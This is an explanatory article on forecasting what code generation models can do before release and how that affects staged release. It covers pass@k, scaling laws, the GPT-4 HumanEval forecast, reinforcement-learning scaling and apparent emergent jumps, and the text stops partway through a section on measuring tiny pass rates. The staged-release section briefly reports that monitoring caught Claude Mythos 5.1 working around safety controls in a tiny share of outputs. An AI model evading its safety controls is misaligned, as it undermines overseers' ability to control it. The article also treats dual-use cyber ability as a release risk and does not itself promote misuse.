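# Forecasting what code generation models can do before release, and what the uncertainty means for staged release

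## What does it mean to forecast a code model before release?

A code generation model is a language model that writes or edits computer programs. A well-known early example is OpenAI's Codex from 2021, a version of which powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. As of late 2026, the strongest models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, can work on a software project for many hours with little human help. The skill that repairs a program can also help someone break into one, so a developer has to decide whether to release a new model to everybody, to a vetted group, or to nobody yet. Forecasting means stating what the model will be able to do, and what effects its use will have, before anyone can observe either.

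### From a trained model to a working agent

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer has the model predict each next piece of text (a token) in a huge body of text and code, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to improve the predictions. The loss measures how bad the predictions still are. For code models, pretraining can continue on a narrower set of data. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, started from OpenAI's general-purpose GPT models and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python from public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The resulting Codex model with 12 billion parameters solved 28.8% of their test problems in one try, while a GPT model of the same size solved none.

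Developers now follow pretraining with a long second stage, post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Part of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that receives good grades. Post-training complicates forecasting because an estimate based on the computing power used for pretraining leaves out everything post-training adds.

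The finished model still only takes in and produces text. To make it an agent, engineers wrap it in a scaffold, software that runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the results and repeats until the task is done. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) built a deliberately simple scaffold that gave the model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and two million tokens. When the conversation exceeded the model's input limit, the scaffold deleted the oldest messages but kept the instructions.

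With that scaffold, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. Top scaffolds typically allow more computation per problem and build in knowledge of the test, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing a test case and retrying. This kind of effort is called elicitation, and here it nearly doubled the score without changing the model.

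The gap persists on a newer coding test, SWE-sweep. Google DeepMind lists its Gemini 4 Neon at 39.0% with the company's own scaffold and 12.8% with a generic one, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores higher with the generic scaffold (11.6%) than with OpenAI's own (8.3%). What a model can do therefore depends on its scaffold and budget, and nobody can properly mark a forecast right or wrong unless it specifies both.

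### Scoring a program by running it

Chen and colleagues graded Codex's programs by running them. Each problem came with unit tests, which feed a program a known input and compare the result with the right one. For example, a function meant to add one to every number in a list should turn 1, 2, 3 into 2, 3, 4. Because a generated program might damage the machine it runs on, they ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the system. Machine translation is often graded by counting the words that the output shares with a reference answer. This works badly for code because two programs can look nothing alike and do the same job, and a single wrong character can ruin a program that otherwise matches the reference. When Chen and colleagues checked this on Codex's output, the similarity scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

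A model's answers vary from one try to the next, so a score also has to state how many tries it allows. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it, the tester draws a larger number of attempts n on each problem, counts the c that pass, and averages this quantity over all problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{problems}}{\mathbb{E}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

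The bottom of the fraction is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and the top is the number of ways to pick k attempts that all fail. Their ratio is the chance of picking only failures, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of picking at least one success.

If a model attempts one problem n = 10 times and c = 2 attempts pass, the estimate for k = 1 is 1 − 8/10 = 0.20. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

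Computing 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67 from the 20% success rate underestimates, on average, the chance of at least one success in five attempts. This shortcut amounts to drawing attempts with replacement, so the same failure can come up twice.

A model can look more capable when k is larger. Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred, but the higher figure assumes that someone can tell which of the hundred programs works. Codex-S, a further-tuned version, solved 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% with a hundred attempts checked against the tests. It solved 44.5% when the researchers submitted only the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability. A programmer glancing at one suggestion is close to the k = 1 case, while an attacker who can try every attempt on a private copy of the target is much closer to k = 100.

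### Four benchmarks and how long they lasted

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them. Four come up repeatedly in forecasts of coding ability.

**HumanEval** is a set of 164 short Python problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each, that Chen and colleagues wrote to evaluate Codex. The model receives a function's name, its inputs and a description in English, and has to write the rest. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, and so the training data, already contained solutions to many published problems.

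**SWE-bench Verified** consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the model receives a report of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Hidden tests then check that the fix works and that nothing else broke.

**Cybench** contains 40 "capture the flag" challenges from four hacking competitions, which require breaking into a practice system and retrieving a secret string. The tasks include cracking weak encryption and working out what a compiled program does without its source code. The hardest took teams of human experts nearly 25 hours, according to AI World.

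**RE-Bench** tests the engineering side of AI research. In one task, the agent must speed up a model-tuning script without changing what it does. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution.

The first three no longer distinguish the leading models. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, lists Cybench scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The top five models in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) scored within 1.3 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Verified.

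OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests required a function name that was missing from the problem description. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce details of certain problems or their official fixes, a sign that these had been in the training data.

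Four months later, R&amp;D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5%, which is odd given the audit. About 82 of the problems are flawed, and OpenAI described them as extremely difficult or impossible to solve. A score of 95.5% means only 22 or 23 failures in the whole set, so Mythos 5 must have passed at least roughly 60 of the flawed problems. It may have learned the answers in training, or models may have become good at guessing unstated requirements. Either way, the last fifteen points are a poor measure of engineering skill.

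RE-Bench is harder to judge. On its scale, where 1 marks the human reference solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 in February 2026, compared with 1.04 for its predecessor. Pimpale and colleagues put the highest achievable average at about 1.67, so there was still room to improve. But none of the four benchmarks appears in the late-2026 comparison tables from Google DeepMind or in those of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, so we can't say that RE-Bench separates the current leaders either.

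Harder tests have replaced the older ones. FrontierCode grades changes to real projects on quality as well as correctness. On its version 2.0, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. The same three models score between 61.2% and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, which has tasks that can take a model close to 20 hours. SWE-bench Verified's own maker abandoned it 18 months after publication, so the benchmark behind a two-year forecast may well be abandoned before the forecast can be checked.

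### When the forecast happens

**Before training**, the developer knows the planned computing power, data and model size, and how earlier and smaller models turned out. Chen and colleagues, for instance, found that Codex's loss fell smoothly as the models grew. Outsiders have less information. Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts for agents on release dates because most leading developers no longer publish how much computation they use. A forecast at this point is the least informed, but it leaves the most time to prepare safeguards or change the plan.

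Some safety policies already depend on such forecasts. Google DeepMind uses a "safety buffer" between an alert threshold and a higher critical level. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. This is a forecast about models that may not exist yet, and it fails if ability increases by more than the buffer between two rounds. The company also tests again when it detects a significant jump, but this helps only if it detects the jump in time.

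**After training but before release**, the developer can measure benchmark scores directly, but must still forecast what other people will get out of the model with more time, better scaffolds and different aims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows the evidence available at this stage, including automated tests, attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous help (red teaming), and outside testing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had access to the model for ten business days, and also had 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It suspected that the model could not fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain.

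On that question, Anthropic gave the most weight to less formal evidence from its own researchers, who had used the model every day and did not find it close to replacing them. The company had dropped its older automated tests of AI research because recent models had exceeded the highest human scores on many of them. Daily use covers messy work that no benchmark includes, but outsiders can't easily check the researchers' judgment, and the researchers work for the company that wants to sell the model.

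**During a limited release**, the evidence comes from real users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, describes how Anthropic releases one underlying model in two forms: Fable for everyone, with strong safeguards, and Mythos for vetted organisations, with looser ones. Real users run the model far more often than testers can, so they are more likely to find rare faults. If a fault turns up once in 10,000 runs, a tester who runs 500 problems five times each has only about a 22% chance of seeing it, while a few thousand customers may run into it daily. Faults can be this rare in practice. Before the launch of Mythos 5.1, monitoring inside Anthropic caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. But vetted users are a poor sample of everyone else, because a defender who applied for access will not try what a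 criminal would.

### What the forecast is about

A benchmark score is the easiest target for a forecast because anyone can check the prediction against the result, if the forecaster has named the test, the scaffold and the number of attempts.

A dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in widely used software, has no such agreed endpoint. A benchmark reports the average result of one setup, whereas the danger depends on the best result a determined person could get from any setup. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, since a better scaffold might have succeeded. Somebody also has to decide how much ability is too much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data on biological risk and then makes a judgement call, without saying which result would have counted as too dangerous. The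 company has been more specific about AI research. It expects a model that could replace its research staff to score at least 85% on CoBench, an internal test of diagnosing real engineering problems, though a model could reach that score and still be unable to replace them.

Trends in dangerous abilities have also been hard to estimate. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and two models then substantially exceeded that faster trend as well, The Decoder reports.

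Effects on society are even harder to forecast, because they depend on people as well as on the model. Programmers have to find the output usable, and passing tests does not guarantee that. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) cites a METR study in which software project maintainers would have rejected a growing share of the changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, because the changes were of poor quality, broke other code or missed the point of the request. Effects outside software depend on how far coding skill carries over to other work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that experts disagree about whether recent gains in reasoning will extend beyond mathematics and programming.

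A model's effects also depend on how other people respond to it. A model that finds security flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, and the number of break-ins depends on who gets it first and how quickly users install the fixes. Because the release decision changes that number, forecasters have to assume a release plan when they predict a model's effects. They don't need one to predict its benchmark score, which is the same whoever receives the model.

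## Can a coding score be predicted before the model is trained?

A developer can sometimes predict how a large model will score on short programming problems by measuring much smaller models, if all the models are built the same way and the small ones already solve some of the problems. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in 2023. The method is much weaker for the coding agents of 2026, because it describes pretraining, and much of an agent's skill comes from the reinforcement learning that follows.

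### Extrapolating from small models

A very large training run costs too much to repeat, so the developer can't try several versions at full size. The developer instead trains a series of small models with the same methods and the same kind of data, and records how much computing power (compute) each one took. The developer then measures each model's loss or test score, fits a curve through the results, and extends it to the size of the planned model to get a prediction. Researchers call this curve a scaling law, but it is only a pattern in past measurements and isn't guaranteed to continue.

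Loss is the easiest quantity to predict this way. Chen and colleagues measured Codex's loss on Python code that they had kept out of its training data, and found that it followed

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N}{5.92\times 10^{7}}\right)^{-0.13}$$

where N is the number of parameters, not counting those that convert tokens into numbers. This is a power law, which means that multiplying N by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 9%, and ten times as many cut it by about 26%.

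Users care about working programs, but a drop in loss is not enough to predict how many more programs will work. The formula gives a loss about 38% lower for the 12-billion-parameter Codex model than for the 300-million-parameter one. The larger model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems in one attempt, compared with 13.2% for the smaller. Chen and colleagues found that the pass rates for one attempt and for a hundred attempts both rose smoothly with model size, following an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) when plotted against the logarithm of the parameter count.

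Chen and colleagues tuned the temperature, a setting for how much randomness goes into each answer, separately for a single attempt and for a hundred. In one mid-sized model, 0.2 worked best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, since varied attempts are more likely to include a success. A forecast of a pass rate therefore also has to specify the temperature. The models they described were already trained, so their smooth curves suggested that forecasting might work but did not test it.

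### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. The first was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made this forecast shortly after the training run began, without using any results from it, by fitting the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. C is the compute, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. The prediction closely matched the final loss.

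The second forecast was of the pass rate on HumanEval, from models with at most one thousandth of the compute. OpenAI registered it before training finished. The formula was

$$-\mathbb{E}_P\left[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))\right]=\alpha\, C^{-k}$$

The left-hand side is the negative logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts that pass) on each problem, averaged over the problems in a set P. It is 0 for a model that always succeeds and grows as the pass rates fall. The positive constants α and k come from the fit, and this k is unrelated to the number of attempts in pass@k.

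The logarithm makes early progress visible. If a model's pass rate on a problem rises from 0.1% to 1%, the average score hardly changes, but the logarithm moves as far as it would for a rise from 10% to 100%. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one problem that a small model never solves would make that model's average minus infinity too. OpenAI therefore restricted the method to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once, given a large number of attempts.

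This meant leaving out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems. OpenAI sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them, and predicted GPT-4's performance on each group. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI didn't explain why. Some problems may have landed in that group because the smaller models got lucky on them, and that luck wouldn't carry over to GPT-4.

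The forecast was successful but narrow. It covered single Python functions, and OpenAI published no predicted total to compare with GPT-4's actual score of 67.0%. It also left out tasks that no smaller model can do, for which the formula has no data. These tasks matter most for a release decision because a developer worried about a new ability wants to know whether the model can do them.

### A worked example

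Suppose a developer has trained two small models, one with a thousandth of the planned compute and one with a hundredth. In this invented example, the average negative log pass rate is 3.0 for the first model and 1.8 for the second. These values correspond to typical pass rates of about 5% and 17%.

Ten times the compute has multiplied the quantity by 1.8/3.0 = 0.6. Under a power law, every further tenfold increase does the same, and the full-sized model is two such steps away:

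$$1.8\times 0.6\times 0.6\approx 0.65,\qquad e^{-0.65}\approx 0.52$$

So the forecast is a typical pass rate of 52%.

Now suppose the second measurement was slightly off. If the true value was 1.7, the same calculation gives 58%, and if it was 1.9, it gives 47%. Those values correspond to pass rates of 18% and 15% for the small model, so three points of uncertainty in the measurement become eleven in the forecast. The developer can narrow the range by training more small models, or one closer to the final size, but this costs money. Even then, the range covers only measurement error, not the chance that the true curve has a different shape.

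The "typical" pass rate is a geometric mean because it comes from averaging logarithms, so it is lower than the ordinary average unless all the problems are equally hard. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 30%, the geometric mean is 52%, while the benchmark score would be 60%. Grouping problems by difficulty, as OpenAI did, shrinks this gap.

### Newer laws and their errors

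OpenAI extrapolated over a factor of a thousand. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how far such a curve can usually be extrapolated, using Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They fitted the curve to the models that took less compute to train, including versions saved partway through training, and then predicted the score of the model that took the most. They measured pass@k on mathematics instead of code, using 128 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark.

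On GSM8K, forecasts for one attempt or a hundred became reliable once the largest model in the fit had about a hundredth of the target's compute. Forecasts for 10,000 attempts required about a thirtieth. For one attempt or a hundred, the error then settled at around 10% of the negative log pass rate. If the true pass rate were 5%, a forecast within that error would fall between 3.7% and 6.7%.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried replacing compute with the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution. The predictions were about as accurate as before, but the fitted constants were far more stable, and hardly changed even when the fit used only models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target. That is promising for long-range forecasts, but a developer who wanted to use this law before training would first have to forecast the probability, because it can't be measured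 until the large model exists.

The best recent evidence on code comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, in 130 experiments, and fitted

$$-\log Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where Q is the share of answers that are correct. This looks like OpenAI's formula, but it takes the logarithm of the overall score instead of averaging the logarithms for each problem. A single unsolved problem therefore does no damage, and none has to be left out.

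They fitted the curve to smaller runs and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. On HumanEval, the predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. On LBPP, a harder set of Python problems, they were off by 1.5 points, but the models scored so low that this was a relative error of 13%, compared with 5% on HumanEval. A more flexible curve with a bend in it did worse on HumanEval (2.9 points) and better on LBPP (0.7), so neither shape is clearly right for code. They also extended the law to repeated attempts, fitted it to smaller runs with up to 32 attempts per problem, and predicted the remaining HumanEval results with an average error of 2.8 points.

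Many earlier forecasts first predicted the loss from the compute, then the score from the loss. Krajewski and colleagues found this less accurate than predicting the score directly from the compute. Averaged over their benchmarks, the two-stage forecasts missed by 4.4 to 4.7 points and the direct forecast by 1.5. The researchers attributed the difference to compounding, since any error in the predicted loss feeds into the predicted score.

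An error below two points is small enough to be useful for planning, but it applies to a jump of less than sevenfold. Krajewski and colleagues also report only average errors, without a tested range around each prediction. Someone deciding on a release needs that range because the decision depends on the chance that the model exceeds a danger threshold.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the records of 144 earlier training runs to forecast how a new run would continue, rather than choosing a formula. Its forecasts were off by 2.0 points on average over 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped law, even though they gave that law the true future loss. The network also outputs a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and the range did so 77.6% of the time.

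This doesn't yet solve the problem for code, for two reasons. The network needs data from the first fifth of a run, so it can't make a forecast until the developer has committed to training. Also, all 66 tasks have the model choose among given answers, and Hu and colleagues expect that tasks that require writing an answer may behave differently.

All these forecasts are about models during or just after pretraining. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a finished model can score, given its pretraining budget and the post-training methods of the day. Using thousands of open models, they drew a curve that 98% of models at each level of compute should fall below. When they checked it against models released in the following months, the share below the curve was within two percentage points of 98% on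 four of six benchmarks.

On hard competition mathematics, the highest score that models of a given size could reach kept rising. Zhang and colleagues estimate that for a model with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. None of their six benchmarks tests coding, but a ceiling for coding scores would probably have risen too, because computers can check answers in both code and mathematics, which makes both well suited to reinforcement learning. The main tests also stayed within the range of compute that earlier models had covered. They therefore show whether a ceiling estimated today will hold for the next models of the same size, but provide little evidence about larger ones.

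### Why some curves hold and others fail

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores closely followed a straight line, after a suitable transformation of the loss, on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell again, scattered widely, showed no trend or jumped suddenly (the next section covers the jumps).

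The 61% failure rate cannot be applied to forecasts of coding scores. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that none of the 46 tasks requires the model to write out an answer. Lourie and colleagues also count an S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, although several of the successful laws above have that shape.

Scores on the same task can also change with scale differently from one team's experiments to another's. On a test of common-sense questions, scores went up and down with scale in one team's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's, where the number of answer choices was different, among other things. Results can also depend on the text used to measure loss. When Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of training data for one question-answering task, the set that looked better depended on whether they measured loss on web text or program code. Developers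 therefore can't rely on a scaling law from someone else's paper without showing that it holds for their own models and tests.

The successful forecasts have several things in common, including a fixed training recipe. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a similar series of models on web text alone, without the code and mathematics they had included earlier, scores on coding and mathematics stayed at chance level. The compute covered much the same range, but the forecast for code would have been worthless.

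Schaeffer and colleagues' results show how misleading a scaling law fitted to an old training recipe can be. Their curve for one attempt at GSM8K flattens out at a negative log pass rate of about 2. Taken literally, a model built like Pythia would never get past about 14%, however much compute it used. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on the same benchmark, helped by some of the benchmark's practice problems, which OpenAI had included in its training data. A developer can use a scaling law to predict what more compute will do for the current recipe, but not to predict the effect of a better recipe, which the developer may adopt between the small runs and the large one.

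The small models also have to score above zero. Krajewski and colleagues kept only runs that were at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy to fit. For hard tasks this can rule out every affordable model. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, propose a way around it, which is to make the test easier by a controlled amount. They show the model part of a worked solution, vary how much they show, and fit a single law to both compute and help:

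$$L(C,H)=\max\left(F,\;L+(A-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)\right)$$

Here C is the logarithm of the compute, H is the amount of help, σ is the standard S-shaped curve, and the other letters are constants from the fit. F is the floor for models that can't do the task at all, and A is the ceiling. A small model that fails without help may succeed when it sees half the solution, which shows where it sits on the curve. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

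This worked well across large gaps in compute. From models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 points (the true score was 25.9%). An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. For this forecast they provided the help differently, by letting a stronger model that had seen the solution influence the choice of each token. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

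The three benchmarks cover mathematics and expert-level questions from many fields, and none tests coding. In principle, a tester could reveal part of a working program in the same way. But most versions of the method need a worked solution, which makes them harder to use for dangerous abilities. A tester has a worked solution for a known security flaw, but not for one that nobody has found yet.

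### What reinforcement learning does to the forecast

Pretraining is unusually easy to predict because every model in the series is trained on the same task, and the loss directly measures performance on that task. Reinforcement learning instead uses tasks and grades chosen by the developer, and the laws above don't account for its compute.

This mattered less in 2023. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, and its reported HumanEval score of 67.0% is for the pretrained model. Developers have since put far more effort into post-training. For example, OpenAI used over ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on its reasoning model o3 as on the predecessor, o1, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

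The older tests can fail completely as predictors of how well a model will perform as an agent. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026), a study led by NVIDIA, compared ten models before post-training with the finished versions. Before post-training, the models score close to zero on SWE-bench Verified, mostly because they can't reliably write a command in the format that the scaffold expects. They can attempt HumanEval, but their ranking on it had a correlation of −0.39 (1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse) with the finished versions' ranking on SWE-bench Verified. With only ten models, this correlation could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that high HumanEval scores predict poor results on SWE-bench Verified, but it suggests that they are of little use for predicting those results.

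Yu and colleagues built a better predictor from recordings of strong agents at work. They replayed each successful recording, running the task's tests after every change to the code, until they found the first change that made the tests pass. Then they gave the untuned model everything before that change and scored it in one of three ways. The probability the model assigned to the successful change had a correlation of 0.96 with the final ranking. The correlation was 0.90 when the model had to pick that change out from failed alternatives, and 0.99 when it wrote its own change and they ran the tests on it.

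*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) takes a related approach to a wider range of tasks. It ranks models by how they process expert solutions, and it includes olympiad programming, on which, according to the paper, earlier scaling laws had not been tested.

Both methods rank models, which helps a developer choose which one to put through expensive post-training. For a release decision, the developer needs an estimate of the score itself, such as whether the finished agent will solve 40% or 80% of the tasks. The recordings in Yu and colleagues' study also came from agents stronger than the models being tested. A developer at the frontier would have no recordings to replay for tasks that no agent has completed.

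The other option is to find scaling laws for reinforcement learning itself. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on this, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters practising mathematics. They fitted

$$R_C-R_0=(A-R_0)\times\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

where R_C is the pass rate after an amount C of reinforcement learning, R_0 is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is.

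A recipe's ceiling is hard to see early on. For example, suppose two hypothetical recipes both start from zero with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half of it after one unit of compute, while the second has a ceiling of 90% and takes two units to get halfway. The first leads by 12% to 10% after a quarter of a unit but trails by 55% to 75% after ten units. Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals in real recipes and found that small engineering choices could move the ceiling. Using higher numerical precision for one calculation at the model's output raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

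With a stable recipe, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a run closely predicted the next 50,000. But this is only a doubling of compute, compared with a factor of a thousand in the GPT-4 forecast, and the forecaster has to start the run first. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the result doesn't show how well the method would predict performance on unfamiliar software. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted similar curves to their own runs and found that how well the curves predicted depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

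Cheng and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning often raised the share of problems a model solved in one try but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 tries, which complicates forecasts of misuse. They attribute this to training making the model favour approaches that usually work. A problem that needs an unusual approach can become harder to solve, even with a thousand attempts. In a sample of 240 questions, the average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, and the drop was largest on coding benchmarks.

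Training can also raise both rates. On a puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the one-try rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-try rate from 34% to 51%. On a set of competitive programming problems, the 1,024-try rate moved in one direction after training on mathematics alone and in the opposite direction when the researchers added 5,000 coding problems. A correct forecast of the score that an ordinary user would see can therefore be wrong about whether the success rate rises or falls for an attacker who can make a thousand attempts.

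## Why do some coding abilities seem to appear suddenly?

Some coding abilities seem to appear suddenly partly because of how they are scored. A program that is almost right still fails its tests, so a model can improve steadily while its score stays near zero and then climbs quickly. But improvement in some abilities speeds up even under finer measures, and researchers can't yet forecast those abilities reliably.

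### Smooth loss, uneven abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that a large model's loss on a broad range of text falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters, but that nobody can predict which specific tasks the model will be able to do. It compares this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day. Any one task is a tiny part of what the loss measures, so the score on that task can change a lot while the loss barely changes.

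GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, but the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. There was a smaller jump in programming. The share of generated programs that worked barely rose over a hundredfold increase in model size, then went from 6% to 13% when a Google model grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

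*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. If dangerous abilities are emergent in this sense, a developer cannot foresee them by testing small models.

The programming figures come from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), in which each model made 80 attempts at each of 500 short Python problems. The size of the jump depends on what is counted. Ganguli and colleagues used the share of all attempts that passed. The share of problems solved by at least one of the 80 attempts was much more predictable, and rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of model size, to about 60%.

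Austin and colleagues also gave exact figures for a set of 100 problems, where the contrast is weaker:

| Parameters | Problems solved at least once in 80 attempts | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 35% | 4.5% |
| 68 billion | 48% | 8.0% |
| 137 billion | 63% | 20.8% |

Both measures gained more from the last doubling in size than from the eightfold increase before it. Counting solved problems made the jump smaller but didn't remove it. With only three models and 100 problems, some of the jump may be noise. The gaps between models were also more even after Austin and colleagues tuned each one on 374 practice problems, so perhaps the largest model did better partly because it was better at following the examples in the prompt.

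### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

The best-known reply to the claim of emergence came from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. They pointed out that if an answer counts only when every one of its L tokens is right, and the model gets each token right with probability p, its score is roughly

$$\text{accuracy}\approx p^{L}$$

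The same arithmetic applies to a program with 20 steps that must all be correct. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

| Reliability per step | Average number of wrong steps in 20 | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% | 37% |

Per-step reliability rises by only nine points from the top row to the bottom, but the 20-step program goes from usually failing to usually working. The effect is stronger for longer tasks. A 100-step task looks impossible in the first two rows, but by the bottom row the model completes it more than a third of the time.

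To test this explanation, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they required the whole answer to be right, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, it improved gradually. They also added test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance under the strict scoring. A shorter test had been too coarse to show this.

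Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests. More than 92% of the abilities that an earlier list had labelled emergent appeared under one of two scoring rules, an exact match with the reference answer or a multiple-choice grade. They concluded that scoring had produced some of the reported jumps, but did not rule out real ones.

The formula assumes that all steps are equally reliable and fail independently, which isn't realistic. An agent that runs its own code can notice a mistake and fix it, so it may succeed more often than the table predicts. It may also misread the request at the start and get every later step wrong.

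*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same simplifying assumptions to calculate how long a task a model can finish. At 90% reliability per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 7 steps. That rises to about 14 steps at 95% and about 69 at 99%. The four-point gain from 95% to 99% would look like slowing progress on a short test, but it lets the model finish tasks about five times as long.

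### Measuring success rates close to zero

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, objected that switching to a smoother measure doesn't explain the jump in the measure people care about, which is how often the model's programs work. They therefore kept the strict pass-or-fail score and measured it more precisely by having the model make far more attempts.

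Suppose a model solves each HumanEval problem once in 10,000 attempts on average. With one attempt at each of the 164 problems, it has a 1.6% chance of solving any of them. A model with ten times the success rate has a 15% chance. Both models will usually score zero, so the tester will see no progress.

The method of Hu and colleagues, PassUntil, keeps generating attempts at a problem until a set number r of them pass, and divides r by the number of attempts K:

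$$\text{estimated pass rate}=\frac{r}{K}$$

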